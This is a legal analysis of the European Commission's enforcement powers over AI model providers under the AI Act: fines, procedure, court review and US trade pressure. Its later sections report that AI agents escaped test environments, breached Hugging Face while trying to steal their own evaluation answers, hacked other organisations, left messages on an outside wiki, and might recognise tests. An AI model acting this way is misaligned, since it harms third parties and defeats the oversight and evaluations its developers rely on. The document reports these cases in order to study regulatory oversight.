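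A technology industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). European companies that rely on one model could now lose access through action by either the US government or the EU, so a sensible company would keep a second supplier ready.

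### Acting against the provider's own products

The Office has another route when a developer sells a product based on its own model. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* gives the Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. A typical example is a chatbot app from a leading developer. The Office is also responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

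National authorities, rather than the Office, remain responsible for systems related to products covered by certain EU safety laws, and for some uses in critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts. They also supervise most products that other companies build on a developer's model, so this route gives the Office little help with a model built into the products of hundreds of smaller firms.

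For the systems it does supervise, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which are considerably more detailed than those in Article 93. It can require a company to bring a system into compliance, stop supplying it, recall it and warn the public, or make it inoperable. It can also set conditions that the company must meet before supplying the system. The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall apply directly. If a serious risk remains and nothing else would be effective, the Office can require the removal of online content about the product. If that request is ignored, it can have internet companies restrict access to the website, which gives it some way to act against a product whose maker won't cooperate.

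The investigative powers over systems are stronger as well. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and ask staff for explanations. They can also order a company to keep documents that might be relevant. Article 91 gives them none of these powers in a case about a model. According to press reports, the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff, which may refer to the power to question staff in cases about systems. Unlike Article 91, Article 75a distinguishes between a simple request for information, which a company may decline to answer, and a decision that obliges it to reply.

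The Office may use what it finds in an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Act also covers models, so the Office could apparently use evidence from an inspection of a chatbot in a case about the underlying model. But it has to tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, so it couldn't properly announce an inspection about the labelling of AI-generated images and then search for the results of biological-weapons tests. Most leading developers also do much of their research outside the EU, where the Office has no right of entry.

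In a full case against a system, the Office would normally open an investigation once it had reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance. It would send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it was considering. It could then formally find non-compliance and order the company to correct it within a reasonable period. If the company delayed, the Office could impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the Office could also recover the cost of its work from the company, which should matter because the Office is short of money.

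In these cases, national authorities can ask the Office to look into a suspected infringement, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will act. Before restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system, the Office must notify the authority responsible for each national market affected. Article 93 contains no equivalent requirement for a model.

These powers would be most useful when the product itself breaks a rule. Since 2 December 2026, for instance, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and lack reasonable safeguards against it. If a developer's own image generator broke this ban, the Office could order the developer to fix or withdraw it without showing a systemic risk. But other businesses might still be able to use the underlying model through an API, so the Office would need to consider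 whether to act against the model too.

This route is less suited to the dangers Article 55 is meant to address. A chatbot that gives good advice on making a pathogen doesn't necessarily breach any of the rules for AI systems, most of which concern banned practices, transparency and high-risk uses. The model's provider has the duty to assess and reduce that danger. Unless the Office can find a breach in the product as well, it has to use Article 93.

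## Fines, the rights of the provider and review by the Court

If a provider refuses to cooperate, the Commission's main response is a fine under Article 101. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the provider can then challenge the fine in court.

### What the Commission can fine

Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently:

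- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The "relevant provisions" presumably include all the duties in Articles 53 to 55, from publishing a summary of the training content to assessing systemic risks. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access without showing that it breached any of those duties, so a developer could face a large fine for refusing to let its model be tested even if the model is safe.

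The Act doesn't define intent or negligence, but the Court of Justice has interpreted the same words strictly in competition law. In a 2013 case about a freight cartel that included Schenker, the Court held that a company can't escape a fine just because its lawyers wrongly told it its conduct was lawful. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped tests for biological risks on a consultant's advice could probably still be negligent.

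A developer that tests carefully but wrongly concludes that its model is safe may not have infringed the Act at all, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to guarantee the result. Even if it has infringed the Act, it could argue that no competent developer would have found the flaw. The Commission will therefore find it easier to fine a company for a careless self-assessment than for a careful but mistaken one.

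### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, each additional €1 billion of turnover adds €30 million to the maximum.

Other EU digital laws allow larger fines. Christoph gives maximums of 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act and 4% of turnover or €20 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

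| Worldwide annual turnover | AI Act, Article 101 | GDPR | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €20 million | €6 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €20 million | €30 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €200 million | €300 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €800 million | €1.2 billion |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €12 billion | €18 billion |

Christoph puts the maximum fine under Article 101 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. This assumes that the whole group's turnover counts. The Article refers to the provider's turnover, and Google might argue that this means only the company that develops its models. In competition law, the Commission can normally count the whole group, and it would surely want to do the same here. Otherwise a group could lower its maximum fine by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with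 little turnover.

OpenAI and Anthropic earned far less than Alphabet in 2025, so the maximum fine for either would be far lower in a decision made in 2026. It would be €360 million on a turnover of €12 billion, and €150 million on €5 billion. The year of the decision could matter a lot for such fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover rose from €10 billion in one financial year to €40 billion in the next, its maximum fine would rise from €300 million to €1.2 billion as soon as the second year ended.

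The fixed sum matters most to small developers. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine of €15 million. Sorena's compliance guide *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains that the Act's general penalties, which mostly concern AI systems, protect small firms by applying the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 has no such rule, so a small model developer has to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

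The general penalties may also explain why Christoph, writing in Lawfare in May 2026, gave too low a maximum fine for refusing information or access. Sorena lists Christoph's figures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, among the general penalties, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access to its model, whereas Christoph's figures imply a maximum of €200 million.

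Article 101 doesn't specify whether the maximum fine applies to each infringement or to a whole case. If a provider failed to assess a risk and then lied about it, the Commission could argue that these are separate infringements, each subject to a fine of up to 3%. The total would still have to be proportionate.

A fine could be much smaller than the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and take account of commitments the provider has made, but the Article contains no formula. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant online platforms, which allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. That was less than 0.3% of the Alphabet group's turnover, based on Christoph's figure. The same share of a €20 billion turnover would be about €60 million. The two laws cover very different conduct,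 so this is only a rough guide.

### From opening a case to the provider's reply

The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out the procedure. A case that may lead to a fine begins when the Commission opens proceedings. By then it may have requested documents, evaluated the model and, in an emergency, ordered interim measures. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to announce that it has opened proceedings or to finish them by a set deadline.

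If the Commission thinks it can prove an infringement, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The March draft of the regulation proposed a minimum of 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The provider can ask for more time, as it can when answering an information request, but the Commission doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late.

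The reply can't exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or about 235,000 characters in total. The regulation also specifies the font size and margins. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they only contain evidence and their number and length are proportionate. A company can therefore attach its full test results, but it can't use an annex to continue its legal argument.

Fifty pages should be enough for most cases, but three weeks may be too short. Suppose the findings rest on an evaluation in which a model broke into a simulated hospital network in 30 of 200 attempts. The company might want to repeat the test with its latest safeguards and have an outside laboratory check the results. It could perhaps rerun the test in three weeks, but would struggle to find a laboratory, agree a contract and get a report in that time. A company that had already discussed the problem with the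 AI Office would be better prepared.

The regulation provides only for a written reply. In competition cases, a company can also ask for an oral hearing, where it can present its case to officials and bring its own experts. A hearing would be useful in a dispute about a model, since officials could ask an engineer to explain a result that the written reply left unclear. The regulation doesn't prevent the Commission from inviting a provider to a meeting, but the provider can't insist on one.

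### Access to the Commission's file

Once a provider has received the findings, it can ask for access to the Commission's file, because it can't answer the findings properly without seeing the evidence. The provider itself gets every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets and confidential information removed.

Normally, only outside lawyers, economists or technical experts hired by the provider can see the rest of the file, and see it without redactions. The provider must give the Commission their names in advance. They can't be employees of the provider and mustn't tell it what the documents say. The Commission may make them read some or all of the documents at its premises. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for the provider or one of its competitors within three years of the end of the investigation.

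These restrictions make sense because the file might contain a rival's test results or details of how the rival protects its model. But they could also make it harder to challenge a technical finding, because the engineers who trained a model usually understand best why it behaved as it did, and they can't read the unredacted evidence. An outside expert who finds something important has one week to ask the Commission for a version that the provider can see. The expert can also ask the Commission to let more outside experts read the unredacted evidence, but the Commission will agree only if this is indispensable to the provider's defence.

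In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts, if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh its value to the defence. The right of access also excludes internal documents of the Commission, the Board and the scientific panel. A provider therefore can't normally find out how panel members argued about an alert, though the Commission may disclose internal information that it needs to prove an infringement.

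Anyone who voluntarily gives documents to the Commission accepts that it may show them to the provider's side under the same restrictions. For example, a small software firm might attach its own test results to a complaint about the developer whose model it uses. The Commission can set a deadline for the firm to identify its business secrets and justify each claim of confidentiality. If the firm doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, and the developer could read it.

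### Closing a case, and how long the Commission has

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. This gives the provider only limited certainty, because the Commission can reopen the case. The regulation introduces its list of reasons for reopening with the word "including", so other reasons may also be enough.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, normally counted from the day of the conduct. If the conduct continues, the five years start only when it ends. A developer that keeps a model on the market without ever assessing its risks could therefore be fined at any time while the model is available and for five years afterwards.

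Any step the Commission takes in its investigation restarts the five years, but it must normally impose the fine within ten years. If a provider gives a misleading answer in October 2026, the Commission initially has until October 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sends the provider another request about the matter in September 2030, a new five-year period runs until September 2035. Further steps could extend this again, but not beyond October 2036. Only time the case spends before the EU courts can extend the ten-year limit.

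These periods are long for a regulator of AI. Ten years is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has been on the market, and by then the people who tested the model will probably have left the company. But long periods help the Commission when evidence is hidden, since it may come out only when an employee leaves and discloses it.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Steps to enforce payment restart this period, and it stops running if the Commission gives the provider time to pay or a court suspends enforcement.

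### What the Court can do

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case goes first to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice itself on points of law. The provider normally has two months to bring the case. Bringing a case doesn't automatically suspend the fine.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's statement that the Court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. For most decisions, the Court checks whether the Commission acted lawfully. If a provider challenges an order to withdraw a model, for example, the Court can annul all or part of the order but can't replace it with a milder one, so the Commission would have to decide again.

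Article 101 also gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. For example, it might agree that a developer failed to test its model properly but reduce a €400 million fine to €250 million because it was a first offence. In principle, a provider that appeals could end up paying more, but the EU courts have rarely increased fines in competition cases, so this probably won't deter many companies from appealing.

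Judges will probably be more willing to change the amount of a fine than to redo the technical analysis behind it. In competition cases, they have traditionally given the Commission some leeway on complex economic and technical questions, while checking that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete. A provider would therefore have a stronger case if it showed that the evaluators tested the wrong version of its model than if it argued that another testing method would have been slightly better.

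Litigation could outlast the model's commercial life. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android operating system, and the General Court reduced this to about €4.1 billion in 2022. The Court of Justice confirmed that amount only in 2026, according to a headline linked from AFP's *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026). A developer fined in 2027 might not know the final amount until the 2030s. The judgment could still help other developers, because it would probably settle what the Act's vaguer duties mean.

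### Conduct before August 2026

Providers' duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* doesn't say whether the Commission can now fine providers for what they did during that year.

This matters only for breaches of the duties themselves. The Commission had no power to make a formal request or demand access for an evaluation before August 2026, so a provider couldn't have refused either.

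The Commission could argue that it would be fining companies for breaking rules that already bound them. Article 101 had been public since 2024, so no company could claim surprise. The implementing regulation also counts the five years from the day of the conduct and does not exclude conduct from before August 2026. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to apply stricter fining guidelines to earlier conduct, partly because the companies could have foreseen the change.

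The provider would reply that the Commission already had the power to fine those pipe makers and had only changed how it calculated the amount. Here, the legislators deliberately delayed the fining power itself. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the EU courts apply this principle to competition fines. No fine under Article 101 applied to model providers before August 2026. The provider seems to have the better argument, at least for conduct that had completely ended by then.

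Much of the conduct the Commission cares about will still be going on when its fining power begins in August 2026. A developer that released a model in March 2026 without a proper risk assessment, and still hadn't done one in September, would be in breach after the power began. The Commission could fine it for the later period and use the earlier events as evidence. It would be safer for the Commission to exclude the months before August from the duration of the infringement.

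The incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face became public only days before the Commission gained its powers. Soares reports that an association of small European technology firms called this timing "uncomfortable". If any failure to contain the agents was over by the end of July, the Commission might be unable to fine OpenAI for it. But a duty to report the incident or to improve OpenAI's safeguards could have continued into August. The Commission can also now ask about earlier events, and a misleading answer would be a new infringement.

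### Whether the Commission can impose daily penalties

A single fine is a poor way to make a company act quickly, so many EU laws allow periodic penalty payments, which grow for each day the company fails to comply. When the Commission fined Google in July, it also threatened daily fines if Google kept breaking the rules, according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats* (2026).

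It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments on a provider under Article 101. The sentence in that Article that gives the Commission its power mentions only fines. But the Article also lists what the Commission is to consider when it fixes "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the Commission mentions periodic payments several times in the implementing regulation's rules on limitation periods. Neither text sets a daily rate, a maximum or a starting point for such payments.

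The Act's reference to daily penalties for models was probably copied from another EU law and never removed. The Commission could argue that the legislators must have meant it to have some effect, but courts don't normally accept a penalty that a law mentions only in passing. The July 2026 amendments expressly allow daily penalties, up to a maximum, in cases about AI systems, which makes it harder to argue that the Act implies the same power for models. The implementing regulation can't fill the gap, because it can't add to the Act.

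Suppose a provider refuses to give evaluators access to a model. Without daily penalties, the Commission would have to send preliminary findings, wait at least 21 days and then impose a fine. If the provider still refused, the Commission could presumably make a new request and start again. A large enough first fine might make the provider comply, but a company that only needed to delay access for a few months, perhaps because it was about to replace the model, might decide to pay the fine instead.

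### Pressure from the United States

Most of the companies that could face the largest fines under Article 101 are American, and the US government has objected strongly to EU fines on American technology firms. The Washington Times (2025) reported that President Trump threatened a trade investigation in September 2025, after the EU fined Google $3.5 billion over its advertising technology. The investigation would have been under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices the US government considers unreasonable or discriminatory.

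The office of the US Trade Representative later threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named firms including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. Mistral is also subject to Article 101, so the EU could fine it for its own conduct, and the United States could restrict it because of EU fines on its competitors. The Commission replied that its technology rules apply equally to all companies.

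The Commission fined Google €890 million on 23 July 2026, ten days before its powers over AI models took effect. AFP reports that €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for stopping app developers from directing users to cheaper offers outside Google's app store. Earlier that week, 25 American lawmakers had asked Trump to investigate the EU's trade practices, according to *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026).

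In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, complained that the EU's fines on Google added up to more than 2% of the EU's budget and said that real dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire". *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day and predicted that the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed". Only the Commission or the EU courts could legally reverse them.

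The Commission welcomed talks but said it would preserve the EU's regulatory "autonomy". Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, told Corlin and Ruffino that further American action was likely.

On 25 November, the US Trade Representative proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) describes a dispute over excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, not retaliation for the Google fine. The investigation behind the proposal began in March, four months before the fine. The rate also matches the 15% ceiling in the 2025 EU-US trade deal. The proposal isn't final, and hearings are due in January 2027.

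Threats haven't stopped the Commission from fining American companies. They might still affect how it uses Article 101, where it has no established practice to guide a first fine. Soares reports that, before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use them confidently and argued that the Act's credibility depended on penalties.

Trade relations aren't among the factors that Article 101 lists for setting a fine. If the Commission increased a fine to make a political point, the provider could ask the Court to reduce it, but a provider whose fine was reduced to avoid tariffs would have no reason to complain, and other people would find it difficult to bring a case. The Commission also doesn't have to explain publicly why it never opened proceedings, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had dropped a case for lack of evidence or for fear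 of American retaliation.

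## How the powers have been used since August 2026

By early December 2026, the only formal steps the European Commission had announced under its new powers were requests for information. It had not announced any evaluation, measure or fine. It sent the first requests in August, to a wide range of developers, and later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems.

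### The incidents of July 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that the two models involved, including the company's flagship, Sol, were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies had been testing how well their models could attack and defend computer systems, as Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) explains.

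The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before it had its enforcement powers, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. According to a headline linked from Euractiv's August article, OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. The notification doesn't prove that OpenAI thinks the Act covers the breach, since the company may have reported it as a precaution.

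### The first requests, in August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The exact date depends on Mätzler's account, but it fits Henna Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at its press briefing on 1 September.

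Some of the questions concerned safety and security. Virkkunen said that the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

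The Commission also asked about copyright, contacting developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions on the subject.

Press accounts agree that more than 30 companies received requests, but they differ on what the Commission asked. Euractiv links the requests to copyright. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), carrying a 9 October Reuters interview, links them to safety and says the copyright questions came later. Mätzler's account may explain the difference, because it describes a general request with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. If so, most of the companies probably never had to answer the detailed safety questions. Euractiv spoke to Virkkunen in the week of the requests, so its account is probably the better guide to what each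 group received. The Reuters story also gives a maximum fine of 7% of turnover, which is the Act's limit for banned practices, not for model providers.

The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models and later told Reuters that they included Chinese companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on reporting by Agence Europe, says the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office.

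In the safety questions, the Office mostly asks companies to describe their own practices. The answers should show which companies lack a proper system for monitoring misuse, but the Office would need test results or incident records to learn whether the other companies' systems work.

### More incidents in September

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission told Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, declined to say when the report had arrived.

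The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web, cited by Cornelißen, reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. They may have told the Commission much earlier than they told the public. It's also unclear whether leaving messages on a wiki is legally a serious incident, although it might be a sign of a serious loss of control. Regnier wouldn't discuss the timing but said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

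On 11 September, outside researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages. At that day's press briefing, Regnier said it was high time for the companies to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

As far as Cornelißen could tell, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents. But it was an answer to a journalist and had no legal effect.

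By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But there's no sign that ENISA was acting for the AI Office under Article 92. If it wasn't, its results wouldn't meet the condition for a mitigation order, though they could help the Office decide what to test.

### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The requests about the July incidents almost certainly came in October and weren't part of the August round. As of 11 September, the Commission had said that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not whether either had received a formal request. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the attacks. Stanciuc's December summary of a Bloomberg report also dated the requests to October.

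The scientific panel, which contributed questions to these requests, also held its special meeting on 9 October. The Office either added the panel's questions very quickly or sent the companies more than one set.

Virkkunen's public remarks make the chronology harder to follow. On 14 October, Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Virkkunen named no companies, but the August requests covered the same subjects. Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their incidents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen had told the panel on 9 October that the Office also asked in the first requests whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Office was therefore already asking some developers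 about containment in August. OpenAI or Anthropic could have received one of those requests too, but this seems unlikely because the Commission had left out some companies with which it was in close dialogue.

Euronews reported that both companies had given the Office documents voluntarily, and that the Office sent the formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. Nobody has said publicly what was missing. The companies may have withheld something important, or described the attacks well but said little about their risk assessments.

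The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to Axios reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The two authorities may not share what they receive, but a company would take a risk by giving them different accounts.

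### The expected proceedings

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. People familiar with the matter said the proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

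The Commission had therefore neither opened a case nor confirmed that it would. Other outlets, including Yicai, soon repeated the story, but they relied on the same American report and so add little support. Opening proceedings wouldn't mean that the Commission had found an infringement.

### Does the Act cover testing?

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI models before a company places them on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said the law had never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that such an agent had been put into service.

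A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews.

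The comparison is a good argument for regulating tests, but it's hard to find support for it in the Act's wording. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and OpenAI wasn't supplying Hugging Face with anything. The official's theory would also mean that if two developers ran the same careless test, the Act would cover only the one whose agent happened to reach a European business.

The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data. A model that leaves a simulated network by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

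The Commission has a better argument based on risk assessment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires a provider to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Under Recital 115, a provider should also report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". Both passages suggest that events during development can matter. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle.

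A developer could reply that it only becomes the provider of a model when it places that model on the market. At that point it would have to consider what had gone wrong during development, but the Commission couldn't fine it for the earlier test. Selling an older model wouldn't change this, because the duties apply to each model separately. The exclusion would mean very little if every experiment by an established developer fell under Article 55.

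Scannell's reading therefore seems right for a model that the company never releases. It's much weaker for a model already on sale, because the exclusion covers only testing "prior to" release. If a company tests a model in July and releases it in September, the Commission can avoid most of the dispute. The company must assess the model's risks when it releases it, and an escape during the July test is obvious evidence of a risk. If the company released the model without dealing with that evidence, the Commission could base its case on the release without claiming authority over the test.

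### Were the models on the market?

Public reports don't settle whether OpenAI's Sol was on the EU market when the incidents happened. The Next Web called it the company's flagship on 28 July, which suggests that customers could already use it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were placed on the EU market. Both reports could be true if Sol was on sale only outside the EU, or if OpenAI was testing a version it hadn't released.

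If the tested model was an unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale, the Commission's guidelines would count the two as one model, so the test would count as having taken place after release. But the Court isn't bound by the guidelines, and the argument could backfire if the model was old enough that OpenAI had until August 2027 to comply.

It's unclear whether the other OpenAI model was on the market. If it was an unreleased model from a separate training run, the research exclusion would be OpenAI's best defence.

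Less is known about Anthropic's models. Euronews refers to a single "recent" model and Fortune to several, but neither establishes whether customers in the EU could use them at the time. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions of the two companies' models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. The Office can settle this with a simple request asking when each model first became available in the EU and which training run it came from. A company would struggle to argue that this is irrelevant, because the answer helps determine whether the Act applies.

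### What each power could add

The most useful documents the Office could get from its information requests are probably those the companies wrote before the incidents. A risk assessment might show whether a company had considered an escape and prepared for it. Monitoring records and internal messages could show when staff first noticed that an agent had left the test and how long they took to stop it. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. The answer matters most in Anthropic's case, because a systemic risk has to exist at EU level.

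OpenAI or Anthropic might argue that a question about pre-release testing was outside the Commission's powers. But both companies sell models in the EU, and the Commission could reply that it needs the answer to judge whether they assessed those models properly.

A qualified alert would add little in the Hugging Face case, which the Office already knows about. It could be more useful for incidents that outsiders discover, like the attack on RubyGems, if the Office had neglected them. Panel members have told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

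An evaluation could help to show whether the danger remains, though it can't establish what happened in July. Evaluators could rebuild the test on an isolated network, with a deliberate weakness in its boundary, and run the current models many times. If a model left the permitted area in, say, 12 of 200 runs, the Office would know that the company hadn't solved the problem, whatever the company had claimed in its documents. If the model never left, the result would be less informative, because the model might have recognised the test.

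The Office would have to choose which model to evaluate. Testing Sol would most closely match the original incident, but the Office would learn more about the risk from OpenAI's newer models by testing GPT-6 Astra. It may be worth testing both, since comparing the results could show whether OpenAI's changes had helped.

Measures under Article 93 fit these incidents less well. The agents escaped during the companies' own tests, so withdrawing the model from the EU market wouldn't have stopped them, and the companies could keep testing it elsewhere. Withdrawal would make sense only if the released version posed a similar danger to customers or other people. The Commission might instead order mitigation, such as stricter isolation of test networks and having a person watch long runs. The Commission would need an evaluation first, and the company could argue that the order covered research excluded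 from the Act.

Binding commitments look more promising. OpenAI or Anthropic could offer to isolate its test networks, have outside specialists check them, and warn, within 24 hours, any organisation that an agent reaches. The Commission could make these promises binding without settling whether the Act covers testing. Even a company that expected to win that argument might prefer this to years of litigation. But other developers would not learn where the exclusion ends, and the Commission would face the same argument after the next escape.

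A fine is the most likely way to get a ruling from the Court, because the company would have strong reason to appeal. The Commission would have the strongest case if it could show that a model was already on sale in the EU, that its provider had never seriously assessed the risk of an escape, and that this failure continued after the fining power began in August 2026. The case would be much weaker if it concerned only an unreleased model and a test that ended in July. If a company's report of a breach was still overdue after the power began, the Commission could fine it for the delay without deciding whether the test itself had been safe enough.

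## Who has to prove what: the developer or the regulator

Any case over the July incidents would depend on who has to prove what. "Burden of proof" can mean having to produce the evidence, having to persuade the decision-maker, or losing if the evidence leaves room for doubt. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears most of each burden. Under the AI Act, the developer has to produce most of the evidence about its model, but the Commission usually has to do the persuading, and the model stays on sale while there is doubt.

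### How the burdens fall at each stage

| Stage | Who produces the evidence | Who has to persuade | What happens in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The provider, from its own tests | Nobody has to persuade the Commission | The provider may release the model |
| Information request | The provider | The Commission must state its purpose and, for additional information, show why it needs it | The provider has to answer or risk a fine |
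| Evaluation | The AI Office, with access from the provider | The Office must have one of the two legal grounds for testing | The model stays on sale during the tests |
| Mitigation | The Office, through an evaluation | The Commission must show a serious and substantiated concern | The provider needn't change the model |
| Withdrawal | The Commission, from documents, tests or incidents | The Commission must show that withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | The model normally stays on sale |
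| Fine | The Commission, largely from the provider's records | The Commission must prove an infringement and intent or negligence | The provider pays nothing |

The Act does put the burden of proof on the provider in one case, when the provider argues that its model presents no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. But doubt about whether a model with that status is safe enough to sell counts in the provider's favour.

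In a case about a fine, the Commission's burden of proof is heavy but can be met. In competition cases, the EU courts give an accused company the benefit of the doubt but expect it to respond to strong evidence. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice held that one side's evidence may require the other to give an explanation, and that if it gives none, the court may treat the point as proved. Suppose evaluators got a model to give usable instructions for a nerve agent in 40 of 100 attempts, and the provider had assessed this danger as negligible. The provider would probably have to explain how it reached that conclusion, even though the Commission formally has to prove the case.

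The Commission may need less certainty to order a withdrawal than to impose a fine, because the purpose of a withdrawal is to prevent harm. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists still disagreed about the danger to people. It held that authorities can take precautions before a risk is fully proven, but not on the basis of pure conjecture. The Commission could rely on this reasoning if a model had done well on a realistic test of bioweapons skills. It would struggle if it had only a general worry that models were becoming more capable.

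### Punishing a poor assessment

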